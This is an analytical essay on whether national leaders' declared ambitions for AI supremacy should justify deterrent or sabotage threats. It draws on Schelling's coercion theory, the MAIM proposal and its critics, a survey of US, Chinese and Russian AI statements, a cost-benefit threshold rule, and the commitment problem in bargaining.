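# Whether Declared Ambitions for AI Supremacy Should Justify Deterrent Threats

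## What would it mean to threaten a state over its declared AI ambitions?

A deterrent threat is a warning that a stated harm will follow if a rival takes a stated step. States have long issued such warnings over invasions, blockades and nuclear weapons. Some strategists now want to extend them to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to any country's attempt to dominate others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Meanwhile, political leaders and company heads openly say they intend to win or lead in AI. Such a statement is a declared ambition. The speaker may mean it fully or partly, or may be trying to appeal to voters or investors. The dispute is over whether a rival government should treat the statement itself as grounds for a threat.

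In a hypothetical case, the president of state A announces at a rally that A will "own" superintelligence. A has large data centers and several capable AI companies, but it had them before the speech too. The government of state B, A's main rival, must now decide what to say in reply and what, if anything, to do.

### Deterrence and compellence

Much of the vocabulary for B's choices comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished deterrence, a threat intended to keep an adversary from starting something, from "compellence," his word for a threat intended to make an adversary do something. Both are forms of coercion, and both leave the target to weigh the threatened harm and make the final decision to comply or refuse. Brute force takes that decision away. B is coercing A if it warns that it will disable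 a new data center should A switch it on, but using brute force if it disables the data center without warning. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction written mainly for military officers, Biddle (2020) argues that coercion is difficult, even for very powerful states, because it depends on the target's decision.

A deterrent threat needs no deadline. B says what A must not do, then waits, ideally forever, and acts only if A does it. A compellent threat, which demands that A act, needs a deadline, because without one A can always comply tomorrow. B must also specify how far A has to go, since "go back" is a vaguer order than "stop where you are." Often B must start doing something painful and keep doing it until A gives way.

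Either kind of threat must also come with a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes he will be safe if he stops. Schelling called such promises "assurances" and thought they were easier to make credible in deterrence, because every day that A holds back and B leaves it alone confirms the bargain. In compellence, B has to persuade A in advance that one concession will not lead to a demand for another.

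The threat "do not build superintelligence" is meant to deter a future act, but it might also require A to stop current work, because A's companies are already training ever larger models and nobody can say which training run is the first step toward the superintelligence the president promised. Schelling observed that a threat against something the opponent is already doing "has some of the character of a compellent threat," since the opponent has to change course and the threatening side may have to move first. He thought this manageable for discrete activities, such as spy-plane flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, where the demand can simply be "none at all." He thought it harder with support for insurgents, which is complex, ill defined and difficult to observe. AI development seems more like supporting insurgents. B would have to say whether it wants A to stop all large training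 runs, only those above some size, or only the government's own, and A would need some way to show that it had stopped.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That figure comes from past disputes and is not a forecast for AI. But one cause of failure that Biddle describes would also apply here: the coercing state thinks the stakes are limited and the target does not, as the United States found in Vietnam. If B asks for what it considers a modest pause, A may hear a demand to give up its economic future.

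B cannot deter a declaration that A's president has already made. B can demand a retraction, but A can quickly issue one and keep every data center running. Schelling allowed that the threatening side occasionally wants only symbolic submission. If B wants more than that, it objects to the project itself and has to say what A must do about it.

### Preemptive and preventive action

B might also consider acting first. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the research organization RAND, distinguishes preemptive from preventive action. Preemptive action is force against an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen, and the standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Preventive action is force or sabotage against a danger expected later, usually because the balance of power is shifting against the state that acts. The study's examples are Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's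 Osirak nuclear reactor and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually rejects preventive ones.

Usage is loose. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both, and lawyers are not much more precise. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, warns that the terms for self-defense in advance of an attack "defy crisp definition."

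By the RAND definitions, anything B did to A's data centers because of the rally speech would be preventive, since A is not about to attack anyone and does not have superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats the danger of war over advanced AI as a problem of preventive war.

According to *Striking First*, a government considering such an attack has to judge how certain it is that the enemy would otherwise strike, and how much better off it would be by striking first. The president's speech bears mainly on the first judgment, but B may still be uncertain, either because it lacks intelligence about A's plans or because the future is undetermined. The second reason matters more over long horizons. B could read every memo in the president's office and still not know what A would do with superintelligence,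 because A may not have decided.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrent threats over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the system, putting everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and perhaps gain complete dominance over them. They therefore expect rivals to meet any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, the prospect of which should discourage the bid. The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and broader hostilities.

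The name MAIM echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the nuclear logic, because the Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM rests on a readiness to attack first. He and other critics also doubt that the threat is credible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to such critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe states threatening to sabotage "preemptively" any AI project they perceive as an imminent threat to their survival. In RAND's terminology, much of this would be preventive rather than preemptive. More important for state B, the target they describe is a project, not a speech. But "bid" can be read broadly, and what a rival government perceives as an imminent threat depends partly on what A's leaders say.

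### Four roles for a leader's words

Suppose B responds to A. The president's sentence could have served as evidence, a trigger, a public justification or an aggravating factor in B's decision.

If B treats A's declaration as evidence, its analysts weigh it alongside A's chip orders, electricity contracts and hiring. The declaration may change their estimate of what A is doing a lot or hardly at all, and later findings can reverse the change. Schelling observed that military planners traditionally consider an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions. But deterrence is about intentions, so B cannot ignore the declaration. People can also easily give a speech too much weight in hindsight. In 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defense perimeter that excluded South Korea, and after the North invaded, people argued over whether his speech had invited the attack. Schelling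 knew of no decisive evidence that it had particularly motivated the Russians, the Chinese or the Koreans.

When a declaration serves as a trigger, B has announced beforehand that it will sabotage the AI program of any state that claims sole ownership of superintelligence. This is a red line, which *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, treats as a clearly communicated threshold that sets off the response. If words are the threshold, B can act without finding out anything about A's data centers. That is convenient, but it is also the flaw in the arrangement, because B would respond in the same way whether A was a year from superintelligence or had only a stated ambition and some rented chips. B would also have to decide whose words count. A president's presumably would, but it is less clear whether a candidate's or a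 company founder's should.

Sometimes the speech has no effect on the decision. B's cabinet decided months ago, based on satellite photographs, to disable A's largest site, and the foreign minister quotes the rally speech only to justify it. If the president had not given the speech, B would have acted on the same day and quoted something else. An outside observer will struggle to tell whether the speech was a justification or a real trigger, since B has every reason to cite it in both cases.

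On this account, words are an aggravating factor only when a dangerous capability already exists, and they call for no response without one. Suppose A has an AI system that can break into B's military networks. B would worry about the system even if A's government said nothing about its ambitions. If that government also promises to "own" superintelligence, B has reason to treat the system as more dangerous and to respond sooner or more severely.

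B can treat the declaration as evidence and still do nothing, but if B has made it a trigger, B has promised to act on the declaration alone.

### Making a threat and carrying it out

A state can threaten sabotage or commit it without doing the other. If the threat works, the state never has to carry it out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a scenario in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and they think the threat might be enough without much actual sabotage. They add that this would remain stable only while rivals could see into each other's projects and interfere with them.

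But issuing the threat makes it harder for B to decide against force later. Before B said anything, it could ignore the rally speech without losing credibility. Once B has publicly threatened to respond to such claims with sabotage, ignoring the next one suggests that its warnings are empty, including those about borders and allies. Schelling described American commitments during the Cold War in the same way, saying that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another.

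Governments take on this burden deliberately, because having something to lose by backing down makes them believable. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defense of Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling thought the public ceremony increased an obligation that already existed. He made a similar point about President Kennedy's speech in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the hemisphere. The promise fitted badly with Kennedy's policy of proportionate response. Schelling argued that even if that paragraph of the speech was pure rhetoric, affirming it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

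B should therefore decide whether it would want to carry out the threat before making it. A red line against statements is unusually easy to cross, because A's president might cross it with one sentence meant to please a crowd, with no thought of B. B would then have to attack a major power over a campaign speech or admit that it had not meant the threat.

A vague threat makes it easier for B to avoid acting on it, but A can see that too. Schelling noted that in Berlin, the Western commitment to the western sectors was precise and backed by troops there, while the commitment to the city as a whole was ambiguous. When the Wall went up, the Western powers could interpret their obligation as not requiring force, and the Soviets had probably expected them to. If B threatened A over "dominance" in AI without defining dominance, B could likewise decide that it didn't have to act.

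A has to interpret B's threat, as B had to interpret A's boast. If A believes that B will leave A's data centers alone as long as A stays below the line, it has a reason to stay below it. But A may conclude that B has already decided on sabotage and is waiting for a statement it can cite as justification. In that case, A gains nothing from restraint, and the threat gives it a reason to move faster.

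## What have leaders declared about AI supremacy, and for which audiences?

Real leaders have mostly been vaguer than State A's fictional president, who promised to "own" superintelligence, and they have usually spoken to domestic audiences.

Vladimir Putin made the most quoted declaration on September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. Speaking to students in Yaroslavl, with schools across Russia watching by video, he said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world." He also said, in a part usually left out of the quotation, that he would not want anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with other countries, as it did its nuclear technology. He predicted what the leader would gain but did not claim that Russia would lead. He also had little policy to back the remark, since Russia did not adopt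 a national AI strategy until October 2019.

China's State Council, its cabinet, had published a far more concrete document that July. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated by the think tank New America. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, roughly $150 billion at the time. The plan's main audience was the ministries and provincial governments that had to turn it into projects. It also covers military uses, so a rival could not dismiss it as industrial policy. Still, the 2030 goal leaves room for other countries, since a primary center implies secondary ones.

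### How "leadership" became "monopoly"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended first in its annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. For its stated goal of "U.S. AGI leadership," the commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

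Four months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, described the recommendation differently. According to the paper, the commission had suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence in a desert compound, with the "stated goal" of gaining a "strategic monopoly," meaning one state's complete dominance over its rivals. The commission's recommendation includes neither a compound nor a monopoly, and it would fund existing companies.

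Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had some grounds for their reading. A system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task is close to superintelligence, whatever the commission called it, and the original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb. "Strategic monopoly" is a defensible forecast of where such a program might lead, but they were wrong to report it as the commission's stated goal. The mistake is worrying because they were Americans who could read the full text in their own language. An analyst in Beijing working from a summary could easily make the same mistake, and might also overlook that the commission can only advise.

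### American "dominance" since 2025

President Trump made dominance official policy on January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office. Executive Order 14179 commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Its title, however, refers to "American Leadership." The order gave White House officials 180 days to produce an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

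They published the AI Action Plan that July. It begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and quotes Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." It describes what the winner gets in milder terms, saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Trump presented the plan at a Washington event that the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, had helped organize.

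Officials seem to treat "lead" and "dominate" as synonyms. In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens with the claim that the country "continues to lead the world" in AI. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the country "continues to dominate globally." A foreign analyst who saw an escalation between the two would be reading too much into press officers' word choices.

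The Pentagon has declared a narrower ambition. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and military commanders a strategy memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance." It commits the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote of a race and of adversaries, but the lead he wanted to extend was in "integrating this technology" into the armed forces.

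On September 13, 2026, a reporter at a golf tournament at Trump's resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." A day earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

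He repeated the theme at the United Nations on September 22. "We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He also announced that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence." The line from Ireland reappears as "whoever wins super intelligence wins" in Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026), but Stan credits that wording to Fox News alone and notes that outlets transcribed the speech differently. A rival with a red line against particular words would have had to wait for a reliable transcript to know whether he had crossed it.

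The renaming creates a bigger problem for such a red line. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as "ushering in super intelligence." But *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that US law already gives "artificial intelligence." Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Until one takes effect, an American official who promises to lead in super intelligence may mean any AI, including software that sorts tax forms, while the strategists who proposed MAIM use nearly the same word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything.

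Beijing did not treat the new term as a threat. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the term's use in the US account of President Xi Jinping's state visit, said that China "respects their choice of the term," according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," a task force of four officials despite its military-sounding name. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its leader and the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump wrote that the task force would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." It is also supposed to consult consumers and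 religious organizations.

### Company leaders and superintelligence

Company heads called superintelligence a goal well before Trump adopted the word, and they meant something closer to the strategists' definition. In June 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start a company called Safe Superintelligence with "one goal and one product." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word." That July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In September, Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

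These four presented superintelligence as a product or a scientific achievement. Amodei had gone further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggesting that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and use it to achieve "robust military superiority." The coalition would share some of the benefits with countries that cooperated. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He has no authority over any state, but his plan for prevailing over rival states is more explicit than anything in Executive Order 14179.

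A company's aims can be a poor guide to its government's intentions. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump dismissed the idea the next day.

Later that month, Trump and leaders of six companies, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed an accord at the White House. Its contents were mostly domestic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A foreign observer might still take the signing for a merger of corporate and national ambition.

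A government can benefit from a company's ambition without sharing it. Hegseth's memorandum calls for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use." If a company achieves superintelligence and releases it, the armed forces intend to have it within a month, whatever the company's founder wanted it for. A founder's declaration is therefore weak evidence of what the state intends, but better evidence of what it may soon be able to do.

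### What the statements claim

A country leads in AI if it is ahead, dominates if it is so far ahead that others have to work on its terms, and has a strategic monopoly if others can no longer effectively resist it. MAIM is concerned with strategic monopoly, but most of the declarations, as worded, express only an ambition to lead or dominate.

| Declaration | Immediate audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|
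| China's State Council, July 2017 | Ministries and provinces | Leadership by 2030 |
| Putin, September 2017 | Students | The leader will rule the world; monopoly is undesirable |
| Review commission, November 2024 | Congress | Leadership in AGI |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Federal agencies | Dominance |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies and the technology industry | "Unchallenged" dominance |
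| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | Officials and commanders | Military dominance |
| Trump in Ireland, September 2026 | Reporters | Leadership; the winner "wins" |
| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | Foreign governments and American viewers | A large lead over China |
| "Super Intelligence Force," October 2026 | Social media followers | Continued leadership |

The Action Plan comes closest to declaring a goal of monopoly, since a rival that cannot challenge American technology might not be able to resist American demands. But the plan also calls for exporting American AI to allies, and it explains dominance largely in terms of standards and market size. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" is harder to classify. It implies that the race has an end and that the losers get nothing, which a worried rival would expect to hear from a state seeking monopoly. But it could also be something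 Trump would say about almost any contest.

### Votes, money and bargaining

The best-documented other purpose of such talk is to resist regulation. Trump's remark in Ireland answered a question about regulation. In the June 2026 executive order, he said America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." At the UN he targeted a recent call from leaders of more than 20 countries for binding safety measures on advanced AI, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports. The journalist Lance Ulanoff, whom Stan cites, thought opposition to regulation was the speech's real message. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project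 optimism and police yourselves."

Companies have used the race in the same way. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the government proposals for the Action Plan, asking for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI may well have believed this, but it also stood to save a great deal of money if the government agreed.

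The 2026 midterm elections gave politicians another reason to talk about China. Voters in both parties were objecting to data centers that took farmland and water and raised electricity bills, and ABC News notes that Trump kept supporting the centers while other politicians of both parties backed away. A local data center is easier to defend when it is presented as part of a national contest. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat.

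Investors are the obvious audience for company leaders. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, with no product to sell. Zuckerberg published his letter on the day Meta reported its quarterly results and told shareholders to expect capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year. Alibaba's shares rose about 9 percent in Hong Kong on the day of Wu's speech, though he had also announced higher spending on AI, so the rise can't be attributed to the word "superintelligence" alone.

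Some of the talk is ordinary national boasting. Trump opened his UN speech by celebrating 250 years of American independence. According to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, he then praised the economy and the military and said, "Our technology is second to none, and we are leading in virtually everything," before turning to jobs, poverty and tax cuts. His claim in the same speech that the US leads China in AI is much the same kind of boast.

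The evidence for bargaining is more indirect. Trump spoke in Ireland shortly before Xi's visit, during which both governments expected to discuss AI, and he may have hoped that claiming a large lead would get him better terms. American chip policy has been negotiable. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chips in China to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. About a week later, the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

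The chip sales are better evidence than any speech that the United States is not seriously pursuing a strategic monopoly, because a state pursuing one would hardly sell its main rival the hardware to compete. The sales are weaker evidence against the claim to dominance, because Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should become "addicted to the American technology stack." That is a plan for the kind of dominance a software company has over its customers.

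A speaker can be sincere with any of these audiences. Trump could want votes and a trade deal and also mean to beat China. But in these settings he would have said much the same thing even if he had no plan to dominate anyone, which limits how much a rival can learn from his statements.

### The orders behind the words

Hegseth's memorandum is duller than the speeches, but a rival should probably take it more seriously. It sets up seven projects, each with a single leader who must report progress every month. Swarm Forge is to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within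 six months, and he gave every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three more projects of its own.

He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum draws on money that Congress had already provided, but it does not state the strategy's cost. On safety, Hegseth wrote that the department must treat "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. He was writing to subordinates who had to carry out his orders, so he had less reason to exaggerate than a candidate at a rally, though he still had some because the document is public and praises the president's policies throughout.

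Trump also signed a national security memorandum on AI in June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the memorandum directs the military and the intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to establish a reserve of outside experts. The month before, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

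China has also funded its 2017 goal. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The fund is consistent with a bid for AI leadership, but a country with no ambition to lead would want one just as much if it feared losing access to American chips.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research using AI and government data. Unlike the Manhattan Project the commission recommended, it has no mandate to build AGI. Hegseth promises in his memorandum to support the mission's computing platform.

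The American military documents likewise focus more on using AI than on creating superintelligence. Hegseth did not mention superintelligence in his memorandum, and most of his deadlines apply to models that companies have already built. The part of Trump's June directive most likely to alarm a rival is an order to build high-security computing facilities for "future AI systems at scale." The White House mentioned that order in the middle of a sentence about procurement and hiring.

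## What is the case for treating a declared bid for AI supremacy as a trigger?

The case takes most of its steps from the argument for MAIM, which concerns AI projects, and extends it to declarations. State A might become the only country with superintelligence and so gain a strategic monopoly. State B cannot rely on A's promises about how it would use that power. B may have only a short time to stop A, and that time may run out if B waits for proof. So B should respond with a threat when A announces a bid for supremacy.

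### From superintelligence to a threat

The first step depends on how quickly A could turn intelligence into weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop "superweapons," but that its main advantage would be fielding one breakthrough after another faster than anyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), quoted by Mazarr, thought such a state might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an advantage on this scale requires a gain in military power that is very rapid, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

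Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

The claim that the window is short depends on intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. B could disrupt A's project during that period, but probably not afterward, when A could use the finished system to defend itself.

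B can't have conclusive evidence that A is able to dominate it until A already has a system that gives it that power. Any earlier evidence, such as a large order for chips or a sudden wave of hiring, will be ambiguous.

A declared bid for AI supremacy gives a rival early warning that is easy to obtain. Katzke and Futerman come closest to treating such statements as grounds for action. They write that advocates of an American superintelligence project give China and Russia "clear reason to be worried for their security," citing Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991." They add that a rival who saw the project as a threat to its existence might rationally risk war to stop it. But they conclude that the United States should avoid the race and seek a verified agreement with China, and they don't recommend issuing threats in response to such statements.

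The step from the declaration to the threat is the weakest in the argument. The earlier steps would be equally true if A's president had said nothing. The declaration strengthens the case for a threat only if it makes B more confident that A is trying to dominate, or that A would use its power badly.

### "An act of war"

Hendrycks and Khoja go further than most writers on the subject in claiming that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war." They were answering *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 RAND commentary in which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that a threat against such a bid is self-defense. Their claim is partly a prediction about what governments will come to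 accept, since they concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

The red line they propose is an activity, although "pursuing" dominance might seem to include announcing it. They would consider disruption clearly warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI without human involvement. They also reject "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" because a rival could not tell what would cross them. Now that Trump has renamed AI, a red line against claims to "superintelligence" would have the same fault.

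They judge hostile intent by conduct as well. They think rivals would have "ample confirmation" of a state's belligerent intentions if it hardened its AI project against attack, refused to negotiate or allow inspections, and carried on after limited sabotage, but they don't list speeches among these signs.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule makes the choice between acting and waiting more precise. B should act if

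p > C / (s × L)

where p is the chance that A's bid is real, C is the cost to B of acting, s is the chance that acting works, and L is the loss B avoids if it does. If B does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If B acts, it pays C and still suffers the loss whenever the bid is real and the action fails, so its expected loss is C + (1 − s) × p × L. Acting is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, and rearranging that condition gives the rule.

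Suppose C is 20, s is 0.5 and L is 100. The threshold is 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.4, so B should act only if it believes there is more than a 40 percent chance that A's bid is real. The calculation doesn't show how much a speech should raise p, but 40 percent is a high threshold for an unsupported boast to meet.

The rule also shows how delay can make an attack harder to justify. If A spends a year protecting its data centers and s falls to 0.25, the threshold doubles to 0.8, which is how sure B would then have to be before the same attack made sense. Waiting is worthwhile only if B expects to learn a lot in the meantime.

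MAIM's supporters think L is far greater than 100, since B might not survive as an independent state. With everything else unchanged, a larger L pushes the threshold toward zero, as the middle column below shows.

| Loss avoided (L) | Threshold if C stays at 20 | Threshold if C is 20 + 0.1 × L |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 20% |

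Even a boast that B doubts would probably meet a threshold of 0.4 percent, because few governments could be more than 99.6 percent sure that a rival who promises to dominate AI is not trying to.

Critics worry that this reasoning has no natural limit. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon calls it "AGI Calvinball," after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may imagine any capability that the laws of physics allow, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on AGI immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. An unlimited L therefore gives no reason to single out states that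 boast, since it would equally justify attacking a silent state, an ally or B's own laboratories.

The middle column also makes the questionable assumption that C, the loss B expects from acting, stays at 20 however high the stakes become. An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which might be as bad for B as domination by A. If B thinks its attack has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss as large as L, then C is 20 + 0.1 × L. The right-hand column shows that the threshold then never drops below 20 percent. Katzke and Futerman recognize that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the rival finish, but suggest that a state might attack anyway if it believed it could keep the war limited. So B's estimate of the risk of escalation may matter more than its estimate of what A could do with superintelligence.

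B should apply the same rule before it issues a threat, since A may call its bluff.

### Why A's intentions may not matter

The second step, that B cannot trust A's promises, has a well-developed theory behind it. Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) analyzed what political scientists call the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a war and still fight, because the one growing stronger cannot bind itself to honor the deal later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the idea to AI and note Powell's finding that bargaining can break down in this way even when both sides have complete information about each other.

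Suppose A and B share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning and taking everything, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30, to B. A could offer B 4 a year, for a total of 40, and both would do better than in a war. But suppose A will have superintelligence after the first year, and B will no longer be able to resist A. A will then have no reason to keep paying. The most A can reliably give B is the whole first year's benefits, worth 10, so B does better by fighting.

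Nothing in this example depends on what A has said. If A's president promises to keep paying, B will ignore him, because A will have no reason to keep the promise once it has superintelligence. B will also learn nothing from a vow to take everything, since it already assumes A will do that. The commitment problem therefore gives B a strong reason to fear A's growing power but hardly any reason to respond to A's words, which weakens the case for using declarations as triggers.

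Patell and Guest identify two reasons why AI makes promises of restraint especially hard to believe. The first is the power shift problem. A's good behavior today is weak evidence of how it would act once other countries could no longer constrain it, and a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made very rich. The second is the type shift problem. A's intentions can change, because it may elect new leaders or its present leaders may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Hostile declarations can become outdated for the same reason, since a president who promises to "own" superintelligence may be out of office years before anyone builds it.

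Intentions matter more when B is uncertain. Patell and Guest think a real rival would probably doubt whether AI can deliver such dominance, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually. American reassurance would then only have to be good enough to keep the rival from choosing war. By the same logic, a hostile declaration could push a hesitant rival toward war.

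Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives another reason why intentions could matter. He distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States defeat any adversary from one that would let it do so with negligible losses. If the United States had only the first kind, it might still decide that disempowering China was not worth the lost trade or the risk to American cities. B would learn most from the declarations of a rival in that position, because the rival could dominate others but would have to decide whether to accept the losses.

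### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr don't think declared ambitions for AI supremacy should justify deterrent threats. Mazarr, restating their case, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

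Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced work needs data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this view, B could set A back badly without hitting hundreds of targets.

That is a good answer to whether B could do it, but B might still not dare. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the US said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja mention similar American warnings to show that a threat can work without a precise red line, since nobody seems to want to find out how large an attack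 on the power grid would bring a nuclear response. But if fear of retaliation protects the American grid, it may protect American data centers too.
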